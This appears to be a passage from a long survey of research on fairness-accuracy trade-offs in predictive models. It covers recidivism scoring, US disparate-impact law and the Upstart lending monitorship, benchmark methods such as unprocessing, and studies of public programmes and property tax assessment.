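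1 − 2L(1 − L),

which is 55% if each model is wrong 35% of the time.

Singh and Castillo found much more agreement than that. They collected 78 models that were within the margin and had similar gaps between groups. The models gave very different weights to some features, but two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of the people in the 2019 data, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the cases they disagreed on were close to the threshold. Earlier research on benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that this is partly because their models had to satisfy extra requirements, such as never raising a prisoner's score for making progress in rehabilitation.

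An agency could settle disagreements between the models by combining them or by picking one at random for each person. Combining them makes a score harder to explain, and people tend to dislike random decisions. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. A prisoner then counts as high risk only if all 78 models rate them high risk.

| Results for people released in 2019 | Ordinary scoring models | Lowest-risk policy |
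|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Average of recall and true negative rate | 70.0% | 70.6% |

About 29% of these people reoffended, so the policy makes roughly 203 fewer false positives and 77 more false negatives. By this calculation, it does less harm than the ordinary models unless missing a reoffender is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Any rule that flagged fewer people would achieve part of the gain in accuracy, since most did not reoffend. The last row of the table, which gives equal total weight to people who reoffended and people who did not, hardly changes.

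Singh and Castillo defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Prisoners usually cannot see how a model calculates their score, so they cannot point out that an equally good model would have treated them more leniently. The policy uses the more lenient score without their having to ask. Adding another model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so an agency that keeps 500 models instead of 78 will be at least as lenient. It should decide whether it wants that when choosing how many models to keep. Where flagging brings a benefit, the same reasoning would support using the highest score, but a programme with limited places could not give everyone the benefit of the doubt.

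### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns intent or the direct use of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which concerns effects. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Black and colleagues describe the usual test for disparate impact in employment, housing and credit:

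1. The person suing shows that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
2. The business shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

Model multiplicity makes the third step much more important, because it suggests that such alternatives are common. But the law does not specify exactly how much accuracy a business must give up. Some courts in employment cases have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, while the US employment regulator has suggested that a "comparably effective" one is enough. The US housing department explicitly rejected the stricter standard for housing. Regulators have used several wordings for credit. The accuracy margin a researcher chooses for convenience can therefore determine whether a model is lawful.

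Black and colleagues argue that businesses should have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using one that disadvantages a protected group. A rejected applicant usually lacks the data, money and access to search for such models, while the developer is already comparing candidate models. They also argue that a business can hardly call a model "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one. Federal guidelines on hiring tests set some precedent for this in 1978 by directing employers to look for alternatives with less adverse impact when they validated a test.

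In 2013, the housing department put the burden of proof on the person suing, saying this avoids making either side prove a negative. A duty to search partly answers that concern, since a business would have to show what it tried, not that no alternative exists. The search effort required would depend on the business's resources and the size of the disparity. A business could still escape the duty by defining performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies, so Black and colleagues want courts to make it justify that definition too.

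Another objection is that choosing a model because of its racial effects may itself be disparate treatment. Black and colleagues reply that the developer uses race to compare models, and no individual decision depends on the applicant's race. They distinguish this from the admissions policies that the Supreme Court rejected in 2023, in which race could affect the decision about a particular applicant.

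### What happened when a lender searched

The most detailed public record of such a search concerns Upstart, a US company whose lending model uses unusual data such as applicants' education. After two advocacy groups raised concerns about discrimination, Upstart and the groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how it looked for alternative models if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's, which was true for Black applicants.

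The monitor tried different combinations of features and model settings. It measured performance by Upstart's error metric, which covers both default and early repayment. It accepted an alternative if its error was within 10 points of the existing model's, which was the range of uncertainty in the existing model's average error. The table compares two alternatives with the existing model. The public report withholds the exact approval ratios.

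| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error metric | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 90% |
| Change in number of accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Of models 2 and 4, only model 2 met the standard. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, so they probably favour that model. Upstart would earn more in fees from either alternative, while its partners would bear the direct cost of worse loans.

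The monitor also tested whether a difference in error lasts by training a baseline model and a fairer model on older loans. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences may not matter in practice. But the test was imperfect because the monitor had used data from the later period to decide which features to remove from the fairer model.

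Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, and refused to apply the proposed standard to later versions. It argued for measuring the difference between two models directly. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that the two sides never agreed. The monitor warned that lenders may rarely or never adopt an alternative model if it must exactly match the existing model's performance. It also said that, in its experience, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy was common because developers have optimised the existing model for the same measure they use to judge the alternatives.

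Upstart is right that a direct comparison can detect a smaller difference, because when two models are tested on the same loans, some of the uncertainty affects both and cancels out. The monitor's standard also has the odd effect that fewer alternatives qualify when testing is more thorough, because more testing narrows the range of uncertainty. The monitor calculated that Upstart's larger number of tests would reduce the range from 10 points to about 5, and that model 2 would still qualify. But the monitor is right that a detectable difference may be too small to matter. A lender can use statistics to estimate how much profit it would lose with an alternative, but not to decide how much it should give up to approve more Black applicants.

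Other lenders often search less thoroughly. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described a search said they mainly removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance. Some lenders accepted almost no loss of performance in exchange for fairness, though one interviewee complained that they might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it.

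Many lenders also keep data on race from the people who build their models, for fear of disparate treatment claims. One engineer said that developers would be told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another lender let developers run automated bias checks but limited the number, so that developers could not work out applicants' race from the results.

### The federal retreat

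*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that several US federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives while developing algorithms. But federal agencies began to retreat from disparate-impact enforcement in 2025. By mid-2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (August 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact.

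On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the CFPB's change. It was the second suit over the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, says that the new rule also restricts lending programmes designed to reduce racial disparities.

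Changing a regulation does not change the law it implements. According to *The Fair Lending Model*, courts have consistently found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, and borrowers can sue under the Act. In employment, Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into the statute in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it. States also have their own discrimination laws, which still apply when a federal agency decides not to enforce federal law.

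The retreat from disparate impact may still lead lenders to search less often for fairer models. Interviewees in the lending study said their firms looked for such models more because of routine inspections by regulators than because of the risk of private lawsuits. If inspectors stop asking about disparate impact, a lender may stop searching even though a borrower could still sue.

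## What benchmark experiments find

Upstart's monitor looked for fairer models by changing features and settings. Researchers have also designed hundreds of methods that aim directly at fairness. They usually compare these methods on benchmarks, which are public datasets used for testing. Recent benchmark results range from small gains in accuracy to a loss of nearly 30 percentage points. Much of that range comes from the choice of method and how researchers set up the comparison.

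### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Pre-processing methods change the data before training. A developer can give some cases more weight, resample the data so that groups are better balanced, or transform the features so that they reveal less about group membership.

In-processing methods change how the model is trained. The developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the gap between groups, or sets a limit on that gap. Changing the penalty or limit usually requires training a new model.

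Post-processing methods change the decisions but not the model, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. This takes seconds and works even when a vendor supplies only scores. But the agency must know each person's group when it makes the decision, whereas some in-processing methods need that information only during training.

To draw a fairness-accuracy curve, a researcher varies how strictly a method enforces fairness and measures accuracy and the gap between groups each time, on data held back from training. A penalty usually requires a separate model for each point, while group-specific thresholds produce the whole curve from one model. Researchers estimate the method's frontier from the points that no other point beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The accuracy lost in reaching a given gap is the unconstrained model's accuracy minus the accuracy on the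 curve at that gap.

### Unprocessing

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed post-processing for equalized odds in 2016. Many researchers assumed that such a simple method could not be the best available, and published alternatives that seemed to beat it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that two errors distorted these comparisons.

In this invented example, the gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate.

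| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 82% | 0.20 |
| Ordinary model, thresholds set for no gap | 78% | 0 |
| Penalised model | 80% | 0.05 |
| Ordinary model, thresholds set for a gap of 0.05 | 80.5% | 0.05 |
| Penalised model, thresholds set for accuracy alone | 81% | 0.18 |

At the same gap of 0.05, post-processing is half a point better than the penalty. The penalty looks two points better in the second and third rows because post-processing had to remove the gap entirely, while the penalised model was allowed to keep some of it. Researchers mistakenly compared the methods at different gaps partly because popular software offered post-processing only for exact equality.

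The other error is to compare methods built on different models. If the penalised model uses a better learning algorithm than the model chosen for post-processing, it may perform better for that reason alone. Cruz and Hardt address this with unprocessing, shown in the last row. They take a model trained to be fair and choose the threshold for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so it can be compared directly with the ordinary model's. Here the ordinary model has the better scores, with 82% accuracy against 81%.

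Cruz and Hardt applied this idea to 11 prediction tasks from six datasets. Five datasets came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and covered income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. They used each of these twice, once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The sixth dataset, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), concerned the use of medical services. For each task they followed the same steps:

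1. They trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method (including no fairness method), with randomly chosen settings.
2. They unprocessed every model on a separate validation set.
3. They selected the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without looking at its fairness.
4. They post-processed that model for a series of permitted gaps, from zero up to the model's own gap, in steps of 0.01.
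5. They compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on a third set of data.

Step 4 needed a new way to set thresholds when the permitted gap between groups is small but not zero. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and choosing at random between thresholds gives the pairs in between. The method picks a pair for each group to minimise total error while keeping the difference between any two groups within the permitted amount. This is a linear programme, a standard problem that software solves quickly.

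On all 11 tasks, the most accurate model's curve matched or beat every other model's at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. A developer who wanted equalized odds could therefore have picked the most accurate model and addressed fairness afterwards. The theory behind group-specific thresholds predicts this result when scores are close to the true risks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that good algorithms for tabular data already produce such scores.

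On three of the five survey tasks with four racial groups, a fairness method produced the most accurate model. This is consistent with the result, because the method produced better scores, and the developer could then set the thresholds to produce any gap between the groups. Some fairness methods use 10 to 100 times as much computing as ordinary training, which may be why they sometimes predict better.

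### What the curves imply about losses

Cruz and Hardt plot the accuracy losses as curves. For the four-group survey tasks, the curves start at accuracies ranging from 71.3% for commuting time to 83.1% for employment. Each curve starts at the most accurate model's gap, so an agency that would accept a gap of that size loses no accuracy.

Often that gap is already small. With only White and Black respondents, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five survey tasks, and below 0.01 for moving house and employment. An agency that would tolerate a 10-point difference in error rates would lose no accuracy on those four tasks. On the fifth, income, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.16 with two racial groups and 0.38 with four, so a developer would have to reduce the gap much more if the smaller groups were included.

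The losses also depended heavily on the method. One pre-processing method, which learns a new representation of the data, achieved small gaps but sharply reduced accuracy. A study that tested only that method would have greatly overstated how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer.

Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds on tabular data, so their results may not carry over to other criteria or to images and text. They could include only five fairness methods, partly because few others have ready-to-use software. Their results on MEPS had wide margins of error because that dataset was much smaller than the others. Theorists have constructed cases in which post-processing is not optimal, although no such case appeared among the 11,000 models.

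Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They trained a model to transform the features so that relaxing demographic parity slightly would recover as much accuracy as possible, then applied group-specific thresholds. They scored each trade-off curve by the area between it and a reference point with low accuracy and a large demographic parity gap. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the area was 0.82 with the transformed features and 0.73 with group-specific thresholds on an ordinary model. On the tabular dataset Adult, the areas were 0.80 and 0.79, a difference well within the variation between runs.

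The advantage on CelebA suggests that the ordinary model's scores were further from the true risks on photographs than on tables. It is not evidence against group-specific thresholds, because both methods used them. Unprocessing both models would show how much of the advantage comes from better scores.

### Losses in recent studies of tabular data

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, developed a method for organisations that do not know people's race or sex. It infers group membership from other features, removes from the data what the inferred group explains, and penalises any remaining link between group and prediction. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, trained small neural networks with a penalty whose weights different stakeholders could choose. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing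 Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. The table gives examples from each paper.

| Study | Data and groups | Fairness measure, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Booth | COMPAS, race | Equalized-odds gap, 0.242 → 0.130 | 68.1% → 67.8% |
| Lin and Booth | Adult, sex | Equalized-odds gap, 0.046 → 0.025 | 85.6% → 83.7% |
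| Rahman and colleagues | COMPAS, race | Ratio of average scores, 0.55–0.64 → 0.95 | 96.6% → 96.1% |
| Narla | Law school, race | Demographic parity gap, 0.342 → 0.014 | 91.0% → 75.1% |
| Narla | School maths, sex | Demographic parity gap, 0.237 → 0.215 | 65.8% → 58.2% |

In the COMPAS comparison by Lin and Booth, the gap nearly halved while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. That means about 11 more people misclassified in a test set of 3,500. The method's accuracy varied by more than this between random splits of the data, so the loss may be zero. Some other methods did far worse. Removing the features most closely related to race lowered accuracy to 59.5% and left a gap of 0.205. On Adult, a method that balances the data with synthetic cases lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 56.0% and widened the gap from 0.046 to 0.141. Losses of that size come from the method, since others reached smaller gaps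 and kept most of their accuracy.

The fairness result is less certain. Lin and Booth caution that they measure fairness using estimated group membership, and their estimates separate the two racial groups in COMPAS only weakly (AUC 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). The gap between the real groups may therefore be larger than 0.130. Oddly, the method that estimates race also achieved a smaller gap than one given people's actual race, which had a gap of 0.154 and 67.4% accuracy.

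Narla's accuracy losses ranged from about zero to 15.9 points in the five evaluations that reported accuracy. On the COMPAS and census data they were at most 3.5 points, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate. On the MEPS data they were between 7.1 and 13.3 points. Gradient boosting, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, had the largest loss when predicting which law students would pass the bar exam. On the same data, a random forest, which also combines decision trees, lost only 1 point and closed slightly more of the gap.

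### When the objective changes along with the constraint

Some of the loss Narla measured comes from a change in the target measure rather than from fairness. The original models used the default threshold of 50%, which suits accuracy, but the software that set the group-specific thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate.

The effect can be large even without a fairness requirement. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, switching from model A to model B raises balanced accuracy from about 64% to 83% but lowers accuracy from 92% to 86%.

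Something similar happened with data from Lending Club, an online lender. Before the constraint, gradient boosting predicted default for under 4% of borrowers in every income quartile, and afterwards for about 40%. Only about 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least a fifth of all borrowers must have been wrongly flagged after the constraint. The lowest and highest income quartiles were now flagged at almost the same rate, but low-income borrowers were much more likely to be flagged than before.

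Narla acknowledges the problem and says that separating the two effects would take an unconstrained model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy. Unprocessing provides this comparison if the researcher unprocesses for the same objective that the fair model uses. Until someone makes the comparison, the 15.9 points are best read as the combined effect of demographic parity and a different weighting of errors.

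### Images, text and language models

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods on seven image datasets. They tuned the ordinary model as carefully as the fairness methods, which took over 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips in total. Most of the fairness methods did not reliably outperform the ordinary model.

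The loss in accuracy depended on the fairness criterion. The ordinary model was 86.6% accurate at predicting whether people in CelebA have wavy hair. One method that penalises gaps between groups raised the equalized-odds score from 82 to 94 (higher is fairer) and lost 1 point of accuracy. Another raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93 and lost 6.3 points.

Tan and colleagues recommend training the model on randomly altered copies of each image, such as rotated ones, a technique that was not designed for fairness. In their experiments, this improved overall performance on all seven datasets, and the worst-off group did about as well as before or better. But the gap in performance between groups widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-off group gained more, although Tan and colleagues describe the technique as consistently improving parity. Whether this counts as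 fairer depends on whether one cares about the worst-off group's results or about equality between groups.

Some models can answer questions about images without special training. One of them, Google's Gemma 3, identified gender in one set of face photographs with 97.3% accuracy and a gap of 0.9 points between racial groups, compared with 92.8% and 2.3 points for the ordinary trained model. On CelebA, Gemma 3 was less accurate than the trained model, at 74% against 87%. Larger models of this kind were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer, and model family mattered more than size. All those tested date from 2025 or earlier.

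Language models can also make predictions from text or tables. Asking one to treat groups equally has inconsistent effects, partly because small changes in wording can alter the answers. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) instead get probabilities from the language model and use them to train a separate classifier. For a census record, they ask the model how likely the person is to earn over $50,000, then which race the person is likely to be, assuming first a high income and then a low one. They recalibrate the answers on labelled examples before using them to train a small, fair classifier. The method doesn't require access to the model's inner workings or a record of the person's race at the time of the decision.

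Xian and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4o and three models with downloadable weights, using three tabular and two text datasets. The method gave good accuracy at a given level of fairness, and with little training data it beat fair classifiers trained directly on the tabular data. They measured the loss in accuracy against the language model's own recalibrated predictions without a fairness constraint, so this loss does not show whether a conventional unconstrained model would have been more accurate than the language model.

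A fairness method can also reduce both accuracy and fairness. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports experiments on face photographs with deliberately biased labels. At the lower level of bias, ordinary training had an accuracy of 84.8% and a demographic parity gap of 0.062. FairBatch, which adjusts how often training draws on each group, had a lower accuracy of 80.3% and a larger gap of 0.082. At the higher level of bias, another fairness method improved both measures, with an accuracy of 78.0% against 77.0% for ordinary training and a gap of 0.225 against 0.252.

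### Why the results vary

The choice of criterion and the size of the starting gap explain part of the variation. Rahman and colleagues found that correcting a measure generally lowered accuracy more when it started further from parity. In their COMPAS results, however, bringing the ratio of average scores close to parity lowered accuracy by about half a point. Doing the same only among people who reoffended lowered it by nearly four points, although that ratio had started closer to parity.

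A fairness constraint can also widen a very small gap. In Narla's data on loans to farm businesses, the difference in predicted default rates between types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031 after the adjustment.

Very small groups can distort a gap measured between the best-off and worst-off groups. Narla's COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and in a group of one, any rate is either 0% or 100%. With all groups included, the adjustment seemed to increase one model's demographic parity gap from 0.545 to 0.714. Among groups with at least 30 people, the gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

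The data used to set thresholds matter too. A random forest can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores look much better on that data than on new people. When Narla predicted school maths results with thresholds set on the training data, the random forest's gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds set on separate data, it fell to 0.007.

Chance and small differences in implementation can affect results as much as the fairness method. Narla found that identical runs gave different results until he fixed a random seed inside the threshold software. Lin and Booth reran a published method and got accuracies of 84.6% on Adult and 67.6% on COMPAS, compared with the 83.2% and 66.1% originally reported. These differences are several times larger than the 0.3-point loss in their own COMPAS comparison.

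Results can also look better on the data used to select a model. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, one method improved accuracy for both groups on all seven validation sets, but on only two of the seven test sets.

Many studies still use the same old datasets, which have flaws. Adult has about 49,000 records from 1994, when people earning $50,000 were a much richer group than they are now. Researchers built the newer census datasets to replace it. German Credit has only 1,000 records from the 1970s, and coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex. With a test set of 300 records, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is larger than many of the losses researchers want to measure. Rahman and colleagues' curves for this dataset were correspondingly erratic.

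COMPAS has the faulty two-year records that Barenstein found, and researchers have also warned that some of its variables reveal the outcome. Cruz and Hardt left it out for such reasons. Studies that use it do not even share the same data:

| | Records | Racial groups | Accuracy before any fairness method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narla | 6,172 | Six | 68.6% (best model) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 7,214 | Two | 96.6% |
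| Lin and Booth | 11,750 | Two | 68.1% |

Nobody can predict reoffending with 97% accuracy from a defendant's age and record. The inputs probably included information about what happened later, so a half-point drop from that figure is weak evidence of how much accuracy a court would lose by making its predictions fairer.

### Making two studies comparable

Two studies can be compared directly only if they predict the same outcome for the same people, with the same features and groups. They should also measure the gap between groups in the same way. A ratio of 0.8 between selection rates is a gap of 20 points if the higher rate is 100%, but only 2 points if it is 10%. Both studies should report accuracy at the same remaining gap, since a method that closes only part of the gap will usually seem to lose less accuracy.

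Researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the fair model and choose both models' thresholds for the same objective, or unprocess the fair model to check that its underlying scores are comparable. They should also say whether the method uses group membership when it makes decisions, because a US lender cannot use race-specific thresholds, however well they perform in a benchmark.

Finally, researchers should repeat the experiment on several random splits, set thresholds on data not used in training, and report the loss in accuracy within each split. Lin and Booth report how much each method's accuracy varied, but how much the difference between two methods varied would show more clearly whether the 0.3-point loss was real.

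## What studies of real programmes find

Benchmarks leave out much of what an agency faces. A real programme may have only 500 places. It applies a model built on past records to new people, and the model has to improve on the way the programme already makes decisions. In studies of such programmes, researchers have found fairness gains with no measurable loss, gains in fairness and accuracy together, and losses of more than a third of a lender's profit. The studies differ in how they define fairness and loss, and in what they compare the fairer model with.

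### Four programmes with limited places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems in which an organisation can act on only a small number of cases. Three came from their work with public agencies. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers ask for donations to classroom projects.

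| Programme | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Places (k) | Groups compared | Test periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity | 10 |
| Housing inspection, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income | 9 |
| School dropout, San Salvador | Not returning next year | 25% | 10,000 | Over-age for grade or not | 5 |
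| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty | 10 |

They measured performance by precision at top k, and fairness by the ratio of the groups' recall. They chose recall because the main harm in a programme that offers help is failing to reach someone who needs it.

To equalise recall without adding places, the researchers began with past data. For each person, they calculated the recall that person's group would have if the programme selected everyone in the group who scored at least as high. They sorted everyone by this figure, from lowest to highest, and took the first k people, where k was the number of places available. This determined how many places each group would get. They then retrained the model on newer data, gave each group the same number of places as before, and measured precision and recall on a later set of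 people. An agency would have to work in the same order, since it can't set thresholds using outcomes that haven't happened yet.

Without the adjustment, recall in the jail programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in the dropout problem was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four problems. In a separate analysis of Black and Hispanic people in the jail data, the adjustment nearly eliminated the gap between white and Black people. It also reduced the gap for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each test group, but that gap varied more from one period to the next.

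### Why so little precision was lost

The measure of fairness partly explains the result. When a programme can reach only a small share of the people in need, a small number of places can produce a large ratio between two groups' recall rates. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people in need, and a programme with 500 places reaches 150 of them in group A and 100 in group B. Recall is 15% in A and 10% in B, so A's rate is 50% higher but only five percentage points above B's.

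If 50 places move from people in A with a 50% risk to people in B with a 46% risk, the programme misses 25 people it would have reached and reaches 23 it would have missed. Recall is then 12.5% in A and 12.3% in B, and precision falls only from 50% to 49.6%.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. With few places, the cut-off falls high in the ranking, where many people just above and just below it have the outcome. They expect larger losses when a programme has more places or when the features predict the outcome much better in one group than in another. They tested the first possibility by varying the number of places in the jail data, and found almost no difference in precision at any number they tried.

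More elaborate methods did no better. Choosing the best model for each group separately was less effective at equalising recall for Hispanic people, because with so few cases a model could look better for them than it was. When the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%, this method did as well as the simpler one. They also tried adding a penalty during training to equalise false negative rates. Choosing the 500 highest scores from that model balanced recall no better than choosing them from an ordinary one, because the penalty equalised errors at a different threshold from the one the programme used.

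### How far the four problems generalise

Precision did not differ significantly between the adjusted and unadjusted models, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84, but with five to ten test periods, a small loss could easily go undetected. To show that the loss is below one point, researchers would need to test for that directly, as Liang and colleagues did when they tested whether men's and women's error rates were within a point of each other.

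Whether a one-point loss of precision is negligible depends on what the model is compared with. It means five fewer people correctly chosen out of 500 in Johnson County, or 100 fewer students out of 10,000 in San Salvador. In an early test, the Johnson County model's precision was 4.8 times the base rate and 12% better than ranking people by their jail bookings in the previous year. With a base rate of 12%, that is a precision of about 58%, against 51% for the simple ranking. Losing one point would remove about a sixth of the model's advantage over that ranking.

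All four programmes also offer help or protection, and the researchers tested only equal recall. A court that wanted equal false positive rates could face a larger loss, as in Broward County. The method also requires the agency to use group membership when it allocates places, which may be lawful for neighbourhood income but not for race. Rodolfa and colleagues present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that the trade-off is always large. The results are good counterexamples, especially because the adjustments still worked on later data, but they cannot show how common large losses are elsewhere.

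### Property tax

US counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, an estimate of what each home would sell for. If an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $1 million home at $900,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays a third more tax per dollar of actual value. A tax that falls more heavily on cheaper homes is regressive. Smith and colleagues define a fair assessment as one that isn't regressive, so they compare homes of different values rather than demographic groups.

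A study of 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering about 95% of US counties, found regressive property assessments in nearly all of them. The usual cause is a lack of information, not corruption. Buyers see the inside of a home, while assessors often know little more than its size and age. Their estimates therefore tend towards the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones.

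The researchers ran two experiments, testing each model on the most recent year of sales. In the first, they predicted prices with a simple linear model that used three features of each property and the time of sale, then added as many as 12 more features. In the second, they started with the county's assessments and added Census data about the neighbourhood, such as incomes and education but not race.

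| What they added | Counties studied | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved | One improved, the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More property features | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

Among counties with a detectable change in both accuracy and fairness, both improved in 99.9% in the first experiment and 96% in the second. These shares leave out all other counties, which made up 1,381 of the 1,619 in the Census experiment. Adding Census data therefore rarely made assessments less fair, but in most counties it did not clearly improve both accuracy and fairness.

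### When accuracy and fairness part

Accuracy can improve while fairness gets worse. Smith and colleagues give the example of property tax appeals. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $1 million home at $1.1 million, and only the second owner appeals. If the appeal corrects the assessment to $1 million, the average error falls from 15% to 10%. But the owner of the cheaper home now pays 20% more tax per dollar of value than the other owner, up from 9% before the appeal.

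They also worked out when a more accurate model will be less fair. Let s be the logarithm of a home's sale price and ŝ the logarithm of its assessed value. One measure of fairness, the log coefficient, is

β = cov(ŝ, s) / var(s) − 1,

where cov is the covariance, which measures how closely assessments follow prices, and var is the variance. A proportional tax has a β of zero, and a regressive one has a negative β. If β is −0.2, a home worth 10% more has an assessment only about 8% higher.

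The mean squared error (MSE) of the assessments contains the same covariance:

MSE = var(ŝ) + var(s) − 2cov(ŝ, s) + bias²,

where the bias is the average of ŝ minus the average of s. Solving for the covariance gives

change in β = [change in var(ŝ) + change in bias² − change in MSE] / [2 × var(s)].

The paper's formula reverses the sign of the bias term, which makes no difference if the two models have the same average prediction. In that case, a more accurate model is less fair only if the variance of its predictions falls by more than its MSE does. The table gives an invented example in which var(s) is 0.25.

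| Model | Variance of predictions | MSE | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.52 |
| Model with more features | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| Model that predicts closer to the average | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.60 |

Both new models are more accurate than the current one. The last model is less fair because its predictions are closer to the average, so it overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones even more.

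More information usually has the opposite effect, because the model can then distinguish cheap homes from expensive ones. In the Census experiment, assessments tended to fall for cheaper homes and rise for more expensive ones. For some models, the link between accuracy and fairness is exact. If each prediction equals the average log price of homes with the same features, then cov(ŝ, s) = var(ŝ), and β equals R² − 1, where R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the model explains. Any increase in R² then improves fairness by the same amount.

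A definition of fairness that depends so closely on accuracy makes a trade-off much less likely than demographic parity would, so the near-perfect agreement in the first experiment is less surprising. The agreement was still not guaranteed, because the main results use other measures (average percentage error and a ratio that compares assessments of cheap and expensive homes) and real models do not predict averages exactly.

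### Better data and a fairness constraint are different tests

An experiment that adds features does not show how much a fairness constraint would reduce accuracy, because new features give a developer more models to choose from, whereas a constraint rules some out.

Suppose a model predicts the average log price correctly and has an R² of 0.8, so the log coefficient β is −0.2. Stretching the predictions away from their mean by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, brings β to zero with the smallest increase in error, but it still multiplies the MSE by 1.25. A county could therefore improve both accuracy and fairness by collecting better data, then lose accuracy by requiring a β of exactly zero.

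Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use the best available methods. Few do, and in a 2019 survey only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation models. For a county that still relies on valuation tables, the useful comparison is with current practice. Cook County adopted a model based on decision trees in 2019 and has since cut taxes by more than $1 billion for owners of the cheapest 70% of homes.

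The study treats a home's sale price as its true value, although other research has found that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less than comparable homes elsewhere. Counties often overtax the owners of these homes, so bringing assessments closer to sale prices would still help them, but it would not correct the low prices.

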